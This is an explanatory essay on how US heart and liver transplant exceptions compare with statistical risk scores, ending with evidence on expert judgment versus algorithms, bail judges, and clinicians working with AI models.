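Coemans and colleagues also found that exception patients in statuses 1 and 2 were in less danger than standard patients in the same status. They still called the exceptions appropriate because no other status would have suited these patients better. Exception patients in status 2 died or dropped out about three times as fast as standard patients in status 3, and those in status 1 about three times as fast as standard patients in status 2.

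The ratios from Johnson and colleagues are lower but don't contradict this. Multiplying the standard status 2 rate in the table by 0.39 gives 4.0, still above the 2.6 for status 3. The same calculation for status 1 gives 21, about twice the standard rate in status 2. This check is rough because the two studies counted different events. The status 2 estimate is also imprecise, and at the low end of its 95% confidence interval, 0.24, the exception patients would be no sicker than standard patients in status 3.

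Most of the disagreement is therefore about which comparison should count, but some of it is about the numbers. Johnson and colleagues' interval for status 1 runs from 0.27 to 0.91, which easily includes 0.72. Their interval for status 2 has an upper limit of 0.62, so the difference from the 0.76 that Coemans and colleagues found is harder to attribute to chance.

In *Best practices for statistical analysis of pretransplant medical urgency* (Lyden, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), members of the Johnson and Golbus teams point to the choice of outcome to explain why their earlier results differed. Johnson and colleagues counted only deaths, including those up to 60 days after a patient left the list. Golbus and colleagues counted deaths on the list and removals because a patient had deteriorated, which is close to what Coemans and colleagues did. Deaths after removal may be missing from the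 records, while identifying removals for deterioration depends on the reason the hospital enters.

This choice affects many patients. Among 18,877 heart candidates whom Lyden, White and Parker studied in *Exploring a New Framework for US Heart Allocation*, 765 died and hospitals removed another 923 from the waiting list because their condition had worsened. Even so, the choice of outcome may not explain the whole gap, because Lyden and colleagues' risk estimates for each status were similar under both definitions. They did not repeat that test for exceptions, and the studies also covered different years.

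All three studies reclassified each patient on the day their status changed, which avoided making exceptions look safer than they are. Nearly half of the exception patients in the Coemans study were already on the list in another status when they got their first exception. Labeling them as exception patients from the day they joined would have counted those earlier weeks as time at risk with an exception, even though patients had to survive those weeks to receive one.

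### What the heart comparisons leave open

According to Coemans and colleagues, exception patients in statuses 1 and 2 had about three-quarters of the risk of standard patients in the same status but received hearts just as fast. Hospitals often obtained status 2 exceptions for patients who had been in status 4 or 6. Compared with standard status 4 patients, patients with a status 2 exception were about six times as likely to die or drop out on any given day and received hearts about 16 times as fast. On these averages, it was easy to justify moving them ahead of status 4 patients, but harder to justify giving them hearts that would otherwise have gone to standard status 2 patients.

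In statuses 3 and 4, exceptions seem to raise patients' priority by less than their illness warrants. Exception patients in these statuses were about one and a half times as likely to die or drop out as other patients in the same status. Golbus and colleagues found similar ratios but had fewer patients and could not rule out chance. More than half of the exception patients in statuses 3 and 4 later moved to another status, whereas most of those in statuses 1 and 2 stayed in theirs until they received a heart or died.

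The ratios also depend on who meets the standard criteria. Before the 2018 reform, exception patients in the top tier had almost the same risk as standard ones, with a ratio of 1.04 in the study by Golbus and colleagues. The reform then reserved status 1 mainly for patients on ECMO and similar support. A ratio can fall because standard patients have become sicker, even if hospitals request exceptions for the same kind of patient as before. After the reform, exception patients had somewhat weaker hearts, with less blood pumped per minute and higher pressures in the lungs. Golbus and colleagues take this as a sign that hospitals had not simply started requesting exceptions for healthier people.

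All these figures are averages, and an average can combine two very different groups. If 60% of the exception patients in status 2 had a risk of 11 on the table's scale, and the other 40% had the 2.6 of an ordinary status 3 patient, the average would be 7.6, close to the 7.8 that Coemans and colleagues measured. Most of the exceptions would then be fully justified, but a large minority would not be justified at all. Telling the two groups apart requires estimating each patient's risk.

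### The US Candidate Risk Score

Zhang, Narang and colleagues (2024) built such an estimate in *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant*. Their US Candidate Risk Score (US-CRS) extends a score that France already uses. It has seven inputs: albumin, bilirubin, sodium, estimated kidney filtration, B-type natriuretic peptide (a hormone that a strained heart releases), whether the patient has a durable LVAD, and whether the patient is on ECMO or a surgically implanted temporary pump. Scores go up to 50 points, and a higher score means a higher risk of death.

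They used 16,905 adults listed from 2019 to 2022, of whom 796 died without a transplant. They fitted the score to data from 70% of transplant centers and tested it on data from the rest. The US-CRS ranked a patient who died within six weeks above one who didn't 79% of the time (an AUC of 0.79), compared with 68% for the six statuses. Zhang and Parker published a notice of a coding error in the study later that year, which is a reason not to rely on the second decimal place.

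The score leaves out balloon pumps and pumps threaded in through a blood vessel, the devices that most often qualify a patient for status 2. When Zhang and colleagues counted these as temporary support alongside ECMO, the estimated effect of temporary support on the risk of death shrank by 54%. These devices are evidently a much weaker sign of danger than ECMO is, as one would expect if doctors also use them on patients who could have managed without them.

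In *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution*, Fatma, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied the score to exception patients. Their team included senior researchers from both rival studies, Sommer Gentry (Coemans and colleagues) and William Parker (Johnson and colleagues). They used only the centers that Zhang and colleagues had held back for testing, and scored each patient with measurements from the time of the exception request.

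| Group | Patients | Median score | Below 20 | Below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status 1, standard | 163 | 50 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Status 1, exception | 178 | 45 | 10.7% | 33.1% |
| Status 2, standard | 687 | 46 | 3.5% | 19.2% |
| Status 2, exception | 1,115 | 42 | 10.8% | 41.3% |

About two-thirds of patients with status 1 exceptions and 59% of those with status 2 exceptions scored 40 or more, which put them in the riskiest fifth of the patients used to build the score. Fatma and colleagues consider these requests appropriate. An exception can be reasonable for a patient who scored below 40, since someone with a score of 38 is still quite sick. But about one in nine exception patients scored below 20, and it is much harder to see why they belonged in either of the top two tiers.

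In status 2, about 130 patients who qualified under the standard criteria also scored below 40, compared with about 460 who qualified by exception. Abolishing exceptions would have removed most of the low scorers from status 2, but also 655 patients who scored 40 or more.

In statuses 3 and 4, by contrast, exception patients had higher scores than standard patients. The median was 38 for exception patients and 26 for standard patients in status 3, and 36 and 19 in status 4. The typical exception patient in status 4 therefore had a higher score than the typical standard patient in status 3, one tier above. In these statuses, the doctors' exceptions moved patients' priority in the right direction, and the tiers were the main source of error.

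### How far to trust the score

The score can be used to judge exceptions only if it also works well for exception patients. Fatma and colleagues checked how often it put patients in the right order. Among patients in statuses 1 and 2, the AUC was 0.72 for standard patients and 0.68 for exception patients. In statuses 3 and 4, it was 0.82 for standard patients and 0.84 for exception patients. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. A score can rank patients correctly within each group and still be too low for one whole group, so they also compared predicted with actual deaths in five bands of risk. They report that the score was about equally accurate for both groups.

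However, the score's AUC is only 0.68 among exception patients in the top two tiers, so it misorders nearly a third of the pairs it is meant to separate. It can show that hospitals obtained many exceptions for patients whose average risk was low, but not that any particular request was unjustified.

Missing ECMO records may also have skewed the status 1 results. In the data that Fatma and colleagues used, 5% of the exception patients in status 1 were on ECMO, while Coemans and colleagues counted 54% among patients who joined the list with a status 1 exception. Some of the gap may be real, since Fatma and colleagues also included patients whom hospitals upgraded later. But ECMO raises the US-CRS, so if the records missed it for some exception patients, their scores came out too low, and the true share below 40 is smaller than 33%. The 41% for status 2 is less exposed to this error, because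 few patients in that status are on ECMO and the score ignores balloon pumps.

### Livers

The liver records allow a more direct test of whether patients are sicker than their scores suggest, because every adult with an exception still has a MELD score calculated from blood tests. *Association of Non-Standardized MELD Score Exceptions with Waitlist Mortality* (Ahn, Kwong and colleagues, 2024) covers only exceptions outside the standard criteria, so it excludes the standard ones for liver cancer. Of 60,322 adults listed for transplant between 2016 and 2022, 17% received at least one such exception. The exception raised their average score from 11.9 to 23.9.

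Among patients with the same blood test results, each extra point was associated with a 2% lower rate of death before transplant, which compounds to about 21% lower over 12 points. If the extra points reflected a danger the blood tests missed, patients with more of them should have died at a higher rate.

Among patients whose doctors asked for exceptions in 2002, each MELD point from blood tests raised the death rate by about 11%, according to *New national liver transplant allocation policy* (Voigt, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2004). At that rate, 12 such points would mean about 3.5 times the risk. The exceptions gave patients the priority that matches that increase, but their measured risk was about 0.8 times that of similar patients without exceptions. MELD has changed since 2002, so the comparison is approximate, but no plausible value per point would close the gap.

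Exceptions also made the overall ranking less accurate. Ahn and colleagues found a C-index of 0.889 for scores from blood tests alone and 0.857 for the scores patients actually held. This means the exceptions put about 32 more of every 1,000 comparable pairs of patients in the wrong order of risk.

Voigt and colleagues tested whether doctors could predict death better than the MELD formula. They examined 1,965 exception requests from the first months after the United States adopted MELD. For diagnoses without official guidelines, doctors chose what score to request, and the researchers treated that score as the doctor's estimate of the patient's risk. Among patients with cirrhosis, MELD predicted deaths well, and adding the requested score did not improve the prediction. Doctors also requested the largest increases for the patients with the lowest MELD scores. Patients whose doctors requested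 at least 15 extra points had an average MELD score of 12.0, compared with 18.8 for those whose doctors requested less.

Voigt and colleagues concluded that doctors' intuition predicts death poorly, which is probably too harsh. A doctor who wants a liver for a patient has a good reason to ask for whatever total score usually secures one. If that total is 27, the doctor of a patient with 12 points asks for 15 more and the doctor of a patient with 19 asks for 8, however worried either is. The requested scores would then be weak evidence of what doctors believed. Voigt and colleagues considered a version of this explanation but could not test it.

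The study's other main result suggests that the requests did contain useful information. Among patients without an officially accepted diagnosis, 14.8% of those approved by the regional boards died waiting, compared with 9.2% of those turned down. The approved patients had not waited longer for a liver. Their higher MELD scores explained part of the difference, and what remained after adjusting for MELD was at the edge of statistical significance. So the doctors' descriptions may have helped identify sicker patients, even though the numbers they asked for did not.

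### Children

Exceptions are especially common for children, and the gap in risk is at least as wide. In *Status Exceptions and Misalignment of Medical Urgency in U.S. Pediatric Heart Transplantation*, Ahn, Attia and colleagues (2026) followed 6,026 children listed for a heart between 2016 and 2025. More than a quarter received exceptions, and those children died or deteriorated at 0.41 times the rate of children who met the standard criteria. In the top tier, they had the best survival of any group. The C-index was 0.694 with exceptions and would have been 0.713 without them, a small improvement. Either figure is poor for a system that decides which child gets a heart first.

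Daniel Ahn, the study's first author, blames the tiers more than the doctors. The waitlist for children's hearts has only three statuses, and about 60% of children start in the highest, he explains in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Daniel Ahn, MD, BS, discusses the need for pediatric heart transplant policy reform* (2026). With so many children in that status, their order depends largely on who joined the list first, and doctors feel pressure to get their own patients into it. The criteria also don't reflect that some children wait more than a year because few donors match their blood type and weight.

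Before the criteria for allocating hearts to children changed in 2016, exception patients in the top tier were as likely to die waiting as standard patients, according to earlier research summarized in *Utilization of Exception Requests After Implementation of the National Heart Review Board for Pediatrics*. Studies of the years since then have found lower mortality among exception patients. In children, as in adults, the gap appeared after a reform changed the criteria for the top tier. This fits the idea that the comparison group changed, though hospitals also began to use exceptions more.

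More than half of US children on the liver waiting list receive an exception or a status upgrade, according to *The Accuracy of Nonstandardized MELD/PELD Score Exceptions in the Pediatric Liver Allocation System* (2023). The reasons their doctors give affect how to interpret all of these studies.

### Do early transplants hide deaths?

Patients near the top of the heart list don't wait long. Coemans and colleagues cite median waits of 5 days for status 1 exception patients and 13 days for those in status 2. A patient who would have died on day 20 but received a heart on day 10 does not appear as a death in any of these studies.

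A hazard ratio compares deaths per day of waiting, so short waits alone don't bias it. A group that waits half as long should have about half as many deaths, so the rate stays the same. The ratio is biased when the patients closest to death get their transplants first.

Suppose 100 patients have exceptions. Half are frail, with a 10% chance of dying in the coming week, and half are sturdier, with a 2% chance, so their average risk is 6%. On the first day, 40 of them receive hearts. If those 40 are a random mix, 30 frail and 30 sturdier patients remain, and the expected number of deaths is 3.6 out of 60, which is still 6%. If all 40 are frail, 10 frail and 50 sturdier patients remain. The expected number of deaths is then two out of 60, or 3.3%, and the group appears little more than half as sick as it was.

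Statisticians call this *informative censoring*, and they can partly correct for it by giving extra weight to the patients who remain. In the second case, only one frail patient in five is still waiting, so each one counts as five. The one expected death among them then counts as five deaths, which brings the total to six in 100 and the estimate back to 6%. But this works only if the records show who was frail. Lyden and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of hazard model both of their teams used is open to this bias, and recommend that researchers consider such corrections.

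The bias could explain some of the heart results, but it affects standard patients too. In the study by Coemans and colleagues, both groups received hearts equally fast in statuses 1 and 2. The bias would therefore lower the ratio between them only if the sickest patients received hearts first more often among exception patients than among standard ones. That is possible, since exception patients vary more in their risk scores. Some patients also received hearts under requests that review boards later denied, and Coemans and colleagues could not separate them from the rest. These patients were probably healthier than average, which would have made exceptions in general look less justified.

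In the adult liver study, the bias is more likely, because patients with exceptions move far ahead of others with the same blood tests. But early transplants would have to hide more than three-quarters of the deaths to turn a true relative death rate of 3.5 into a measured one of 0.8.

If most exception patients in status 2 receive a heart within a few weeks, it is also hard to learn from their records what would have happened to them after three months without a transplant. A doctor may have been right that a patient would not survive the year without one. But that patient could have waited a little longer than one likely to die this week, and the heart statuses are meant to distinguish between the two.

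### Facts that nobody recorded

Defenders of discretion can reasonably object to judging exceptions by a risk score, on the grounds that the records omit the facts that led the doctor to request them. The US-CRS does not take dangerous heart rhythms into account, for example, and Fatma and colleagues did not test it separately in patients with unusually stiff or thickened hearts. They accept that it may also underestimate the risk of patients who need a temporary pump but cannot have one, for instance because of a leaking valve. Some exception patients with low scores probably belong to these groups.

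The objection has much less force against studies that count deaths, because these include deaths from dangerous rhythms that were never entered in a database. If hidden facts made exception patients as sick as their peers, they should have died about as often, but in statuses 1 and 2, the top two heart tiers, they died less often. Early transplants can bias studies of deaths, but they cannot change a score taken on the day of the request. The two methods have mostly different weaknesses, and both point to a lower average risk for exception patients in these two statuses.

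In one analysis, Golbus and colleagues adjusted for a long list of recorded characteristics and no longer found a significant difference in deaths between exception and standard patients in any status. Exception patients died about as often as standard patients with similar records. If doctors had been picking out patients with large unrecorded dangers, the exception patients should have died more often. A modest hidden danger could still have gone unnoticed, because there were few deaths in each group. The result also does not show that the two groups were equally sick, because the adjustment removes the differences in sickness that are in dispute.

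ECMO may account for part of the difference in death rates between standard and exception patients in status 1. It can cause serious complications, and in most counts, far more standard patients than exception patients are on it. Golbus and colleagues suggest that this may raise the death rate among standard patients. Two patients with equally bad hearts would then have different chances of dying because one is on a riskier device. If an exception allowed a doctor to avoid ECMO, the patient's lower risk of death is partly a benefit of the exception and should not count against the request.

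### Harms other than death

Hospitals made many requests without claiming that the patient was about to die. *Justifying Nonstandard Exception Requests for Pediatric Liver Transplant Candidates* analyzed 1,272 explanations written for children between 2009 and 2014. The most common reason was failure to thrive (not growing properly), cited in 48%, while 40% cited risk of death. A child who stops growing may suffer lasting harm without being likely to die in the next few months. In a study of waitlist mortality, an exception for that child would count as an error, although many people would think it justified.

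The same is true of some adult liver exceptions, which weakens the conclusion we can draw from the C-index. The C-index measures only how well the ranking predicts death, so moving a patient up for any other reason, good or bad, will usually lower it. The adult liver study therefore shows convincingly that exceptions don't track the risk of death, but not how many of them were mistakes.

Some heart exceptions seem to be about access. Lyden and colleagues point out that patients with type O blood, who can accept only type O hearts, are no more likely to die in a given week than similar patients with other blood types, but they wait longer. With a 1% risk each week, a patient who waits 5 weeks has about a 5% chance of dying before a transplant, and one who waits 20 weeks has an 18% chance. Very large patients and those with antibodies against most donors have a similar problem. Fatma and colleagues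 note that some people may consider exceptions for such patients clinically reasonable under the present system. But the criteria in the heart rule are urgency and potential for benefit, so a hospital that wants to make up for a long wait has to describe its request in those terms.

Other requests may reflect disagreement with the rule. Durable LVADs were much more common among exception patients than standard ones, at 16% against 0.6% in status 1 and 11% against 4.8% in status 2. Fatma and colleagues write that many doctors dislike the low priority these patients receive, but most patients with LVADs have a low risk of dying on the list. An exception may be right for someone whose pump is failing. But if hospitals use exceptions to raise the priority of LVAD patients in general, they are overruling a decision about the whole group through individual requests.

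### Would a better score make most exceptions unnecessary?

Ranking adult heart candidates by score would probably make many exception requests unnecessary. Of the 1,293 exception patients in statuses 1 and 2 whom Fatma and colleagues studied, about 770 scored 40 or more, so 60% would have had high priority without a request if 40 points were enough for it. Many of the exception patients in statuses 3 and 4 would also have moved up. According to Coemans and colleagues, France has used a similar score since 2018, based on bilirubin, kidney function, natriuretic peptide and ECMO, and adds points for the small number of patients whom it fits badly.

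Liver allocation suggests that a better score would not eliminate exceptions. MELD predicts death on the waiting list much better than the US-CRS does, yet one adult in six still received an exception outside the standard criteria. However well a score predicts death, patients whose main harm is something else would still need points for it. Fatma and colleagues propose separate points for blood type, body size and antibodies, and for conditions in which predictions of death are known to be inaccurate. OPTN collects less detailed data on children than on adults, Ahn told Contemporary Pediatrics, so nobody can yet build a comparable score for children's hearts.

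The adult score also needs work before it could be used to allocate hearts. Members of OPTN's heart committee worried that LVADs distort the blood tests it relies on, that it might perform worse in practice, and that early transplants had biased it. If the sickest patients in the original data received hearts before they could die, the score would underestimate the risk for patients like them. Lyden, White and Parker responded with a revised version, US-CRS 2.0, which treats blood tests differently in patients with LVADs, includes two measures of blood flow and applies the weighting correction for early transplants. When they tested it on groups of patients who were competing for the same hearts in 2023, it still somewhat underestimated the risk in status 2 and overestimated it in status 6. Using a score with this error to judge exceptions would lead to some status 2 exceptions being rejected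 too readily.

Fatma and colleagues would keep exceptions even with a better score, and would show reviewers the score without letting it decide the case. In the meantime, they suggest splitting each of the top two statuses, so that hearts go first to standard patients in status 1, then to exception patients in status 1, then to standard patients in status 2, and then to exception patients in status 2. The death and dropout rates that Coemans and colleagues measured for these four groups follow the same order, at 43.5, 31.5, 10.2 and 7.8. In statuses 3 and 4, their results support putting exception patients ahead of standard ones.

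## Does expert judgment improve on statistical models elsewhere?

By the 1940s, psychologists were arguing about whether experts predict behavior better than formulas do. Gordon Allport objected that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because he may differ from the rest in ways that matter. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl treated the dispute as an empirical question. He asked whether, over many cases, experts who weigh the facts in their heads make fewer mistakes than a fixed rule for combining the same facts. In the roughly 20 studies Meehl could find, the rule almost always did at least as well as the expert.

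In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies comparing experts with statistical rules at predicting human health and behavior. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Experts did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews, which counts against the view that contact with the patient gives doctors an advantage.

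In organ allocation, even a tie favors the rule, because it gives two identical patients the same rank whichever hospital they attend.

### Broken legs, real and imagined

Meehl thought people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate, even though the formula is a good one, because it doesn't account for broken legs.

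How strong does a new fact have to be before it should reverse a prediction? In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (how often the fact occurs when he goes / how often it occurs when he stays home)

A 90% chance that he goes out means odds of 9 to 1. Suppose he has a freshly broken leg on one in 10,000 of the evenings he goes out and one in 100 of the evenings he stays home. If we learn that his leg is broken, the odds fall to 0.09 to 1, or about 8%. Suppose instead we learn only that he looked tired this afternoon, and that he looks tired on 20% of the days he goes out and 40% of the days he doesn't. The odds then fall to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. Tiredness is evidence that he will stay home, but someone who predicts that he will because he looks tired will usually be wrong. A fact reverses the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on the evenings he stays home as on the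 evenings he goes out.

People who are free to overrule a formula tend to treat minor facts as if they were decisive. One reason is that almost everybody is unusual in some respect. If a doctor knows 20 things about each patient that the formula leaves out, and each is unusual in one patient in 20, about 64% of patients will have at least one unusual feature (assuming the features are independent). A doctor who looks for a reason to make an exception will usually find one. Experience may not correct this habit, because when a patient gets an exception and then a transplant, the doctor never finds out whether the patient would have died without it.

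A weak fact can still justify a small adjustment. If the professor looks tired, we should lower his chance from 90% to 82%, and a patient with a slightly worrying sign might deserve an extra point or two. But a heart exception moves a patient up by at least a whole tier, so it cannot make a small correction.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

A formula can predict more accurately than an expert who has an important fact that the formula lacks, because the expert may weigh all the other facts badly. Comparing their accuracy won't reveal the expert's useful knowledge, so *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a different test.

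Researchers can test expert judgment by looking for pairs of patients whose recorded data are identical, so that any model using those data has to treat them alike. For example, two men might come to an emergency room with bleeding in the gut and the same blood pressure, pulse and blood test results. The doctor hospitalizes the first man, who takes blood thinners, and sends the second home. The first man then needs an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding and the second recovers, so swapping the two decisions would have made both wrong.

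One such pair could arise by luck. But if doctors use only the recorded data, their choice between two patients with identical records is unrelated to which one gets worse. Over many pairs, swapping should remove errors as often as it adds them. The table shows the four kinds of pair.

| Doctor hospitalizes | Who gets worse | Effect of swapping the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first patient | Only the first | Adds two errors |
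| Only the first patient | Only the second | Removes two errors |
| Only the first patient | Both or neither | None |
| Both or neither | Anyone | None |

Only the first two kinds are informative. The test counts the pairs of each kind and calculates how often fair coin flips would produce a split this lopsided.

Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors can use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which combines nine facts about a patient, to judge who needs a hospital bed. The score does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse. The researchers counted an outcome as bad if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

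In 1,000 pairs with identical data on nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. If swapping were equally likely to add or remove errors, a split that extreme would occur less than once in ten billion tries. The doctors almost certainly knew something that no model of those nine facts could supply.

The doctors' extra knowledge helped only modestly, though. If they had chosen at random within each pair, we would expect 44 errors from the 44 informative pairs. They made four, so their knowledge prevented about 40 errors among 2,000 patients, or 2%. The test had little chance of finding a larger effect because the doctors hospitalized most patients, and when both patients in a pair are hospitalized, we can't tell whether the doctor could distinguish between them.

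The outcome measure also has a weakness. A hospitalized patient may get a procedure that the same person would not have had if sent home, which would make the doctors look more perceptive than they were. Alur and colleagues think the problem is small because a different specialist decides on the procedure and because they also counted patients who returned to the hospital.

The doctors' overall record looks much worse at first sight.

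| Who is hospitalized | Share hospitalized | Bad outcomes caught | Others sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

Alur and colleagues describe the score as arguably more accurate than the doctors, and the last column shows that it is right more often, mostly because the doctors were more cautious. The rule that gets 79% right would also send home more than a quarter of the patients who go on to have a bad outcome. With a cutoff of 0, the score catches 99% of those patients, as the doctors did, but the doctors sent home slightly more of the patients who didn't need a bed.

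In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) asked how to use the doctors' knowledge. They sorted the same patients into seven groups within which simple decision trees could no longer tell patients apart. The doctors could still do so in some groups, but adding their decisions to the predictions for all patients lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

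Relying on doctors only where their judgment was most informative looked more promising. One policy let doctors decide for a single group of patients and automated the other 86% of decisions. It caught 97.4% of bad outcomes, against 99.7% for the doctors alone, and needlessly hospitalized 53.6% of the other patients instead of 77.0%. Among 1,000 patients like these, about 136 would avoid an unnecessary stay and about 10 more would go home and get worse. Under guidelines, an automated rule should catch at least 99% of bad outcomes, so the researchers warn against using this policy in practice. They tested it on only 724 patients, but the results suggest looking for useful discretion in groups where doctors can distinguish between patients whom a model cannot tell apart.

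### Doctors and a biased score

Doctors who know more than a model may still fail to correct it. Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

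The software wrongly used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. Because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, it ranked Black patients lower than their health warranted. At the score that led to automatic selection for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

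Doctors had a chance to correct this. If a patient's score was in the top 45%, their primary care doctor was shown details from the patient's records and asked whether the patient would benefit from the program. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with those whom other methods would have picked.

| How patients are chosen | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% |
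| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Sickest first among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Sickest first overall | 29.2% |
| Highest predicted cost first | 17.2% |

For the two "sickest first" rows, the researchers trained a new model to predict active chronic illness instead of cost. The third row is the fairest comparison with the doctors because it keeps the original scores and changes only the selection among patients whom the software had ranked about equally. This selection would have raised the Black share by 8.6 percentage points over a random choice. The doctors raised it by 0.9 points over a random choice, which could easily be chance.

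Some of the shortfall may not be the doctors' fault, because enrollment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended, that the simulations could not include. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who relies on clinicians to catch what a score misses. Changing what the software predicted would have done roughly ten times as much as the doctors did, even though the information was in the patients' records and the system had asked the doctors to look.

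### Judges who overrule risk scores

The most detailed study of overrides comes from the courts. In many US cities, an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention, which the judge can overrule. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in one large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

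A judge may overrule the algorithm because she prefers to release more people, not because she thinks its predictions are wrong. To separate preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they asked how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

The difficulty is that a detained defendant has no opportunity to miss court, so nobody can observe what he would have done. The researchers relied on the fact that the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so their defendants show how that whole group behaves. Where no judge was lenient enough, the researchers extrapolated from the pattern across the others. (Early transplants leave a similar gap in studies of exceptions, but centers do not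 receive their patients at random.)

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points above what it would have been under the algorithm, or 24 more defendants in every 1,000 released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overruling it at random.

The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from that data alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The other judges did worse than the model of theirs, which means that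 the extra information mostly added noise.

In a survey, skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while less skilled judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, but this did not detectably reduce misconduct.

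Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but they could not reliably identify which ones did, even though the judges averaged about 600 cases each. It would therefore be hard to let only the best tenth of decision-makers overrule a model. A regulator would have much less evidence about a heart program with a few dozen exception patients, of whom a handful die.

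The findings about judges may also not apply well to doctors. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the report left out. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies of doctors that suggest different conclusions. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification, and that many doctors' choices were no better than random. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, which may mean that experts know when a guideline doesn't apply.

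### Clinicians working with AI models

Recent AI models can read a whole case description, including details that a score with nine inputs would ignore. The early trials tested models that are now outdated, but they revealed a problem that has persisted. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those who could not had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that performed much better than they did. They may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

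The result depends on the task and on how clinicians and AI work together. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a second trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than diagnose them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case. In 2025, *From Tool to Teammate* tested a system designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 participating clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either score clinicians achieved with its help.

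So clinicians clearly did better with the AI's help, but there is no sign that the two together did better than the AI alone. An invented example shows why beating the AI is hard. Suppose that out of 100 cases, the AI is right in 90 and the doctor in 75. Both are right in 70, only the AI in 20, only the doctor in 5, and neither in 5. If the pair always chose the correct answer when either had it, they would get 95 right. But if they used the doctor's answer in half of their disagreements, regardless of who was right, they would get 82 or 83, fewer than the AI's 90. Even if the doctor never gave up a correct answer, the pair would beat the AI only if the doctor accepted its answer in more than 15 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right.

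Doctors can also defer to models too readily. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found this alongside a gain in accuracy, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. A doctor who has come to rely on a model will tend to share its mistakes and so be little use as a check on it. The same could happen to transplant review boards if they see a patient's risk score before reading the center's argument, as some researchers have proposed for heart transplants.

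Most trials from 2026 can show whether AI helps doctors, but not whether doctors add anything to the AI. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted care with usual care, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* assigned 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, to work with or without AI. Meanwhile, the models keep improving. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) reported in October that a new Microsoft system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. As a model becomes more accurate, doctors have fewer errors to correct, and each mistaken override does more harm.

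Neither of the two trials that also scored the AI alone found that doctors using the AI did better than the AI by itself. But the doctors and the AI read the same written cases, so these trials repeat Meehl's comparison of who combines a given set of facts better. They leave out whatever a doctor might learn by examining the patient, and the emergency room study suggests that this is what the doctor contributes. If so, it makes sense for doctors to supply the missing facts and for the model to weight them.

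### What carries over to organ allocation

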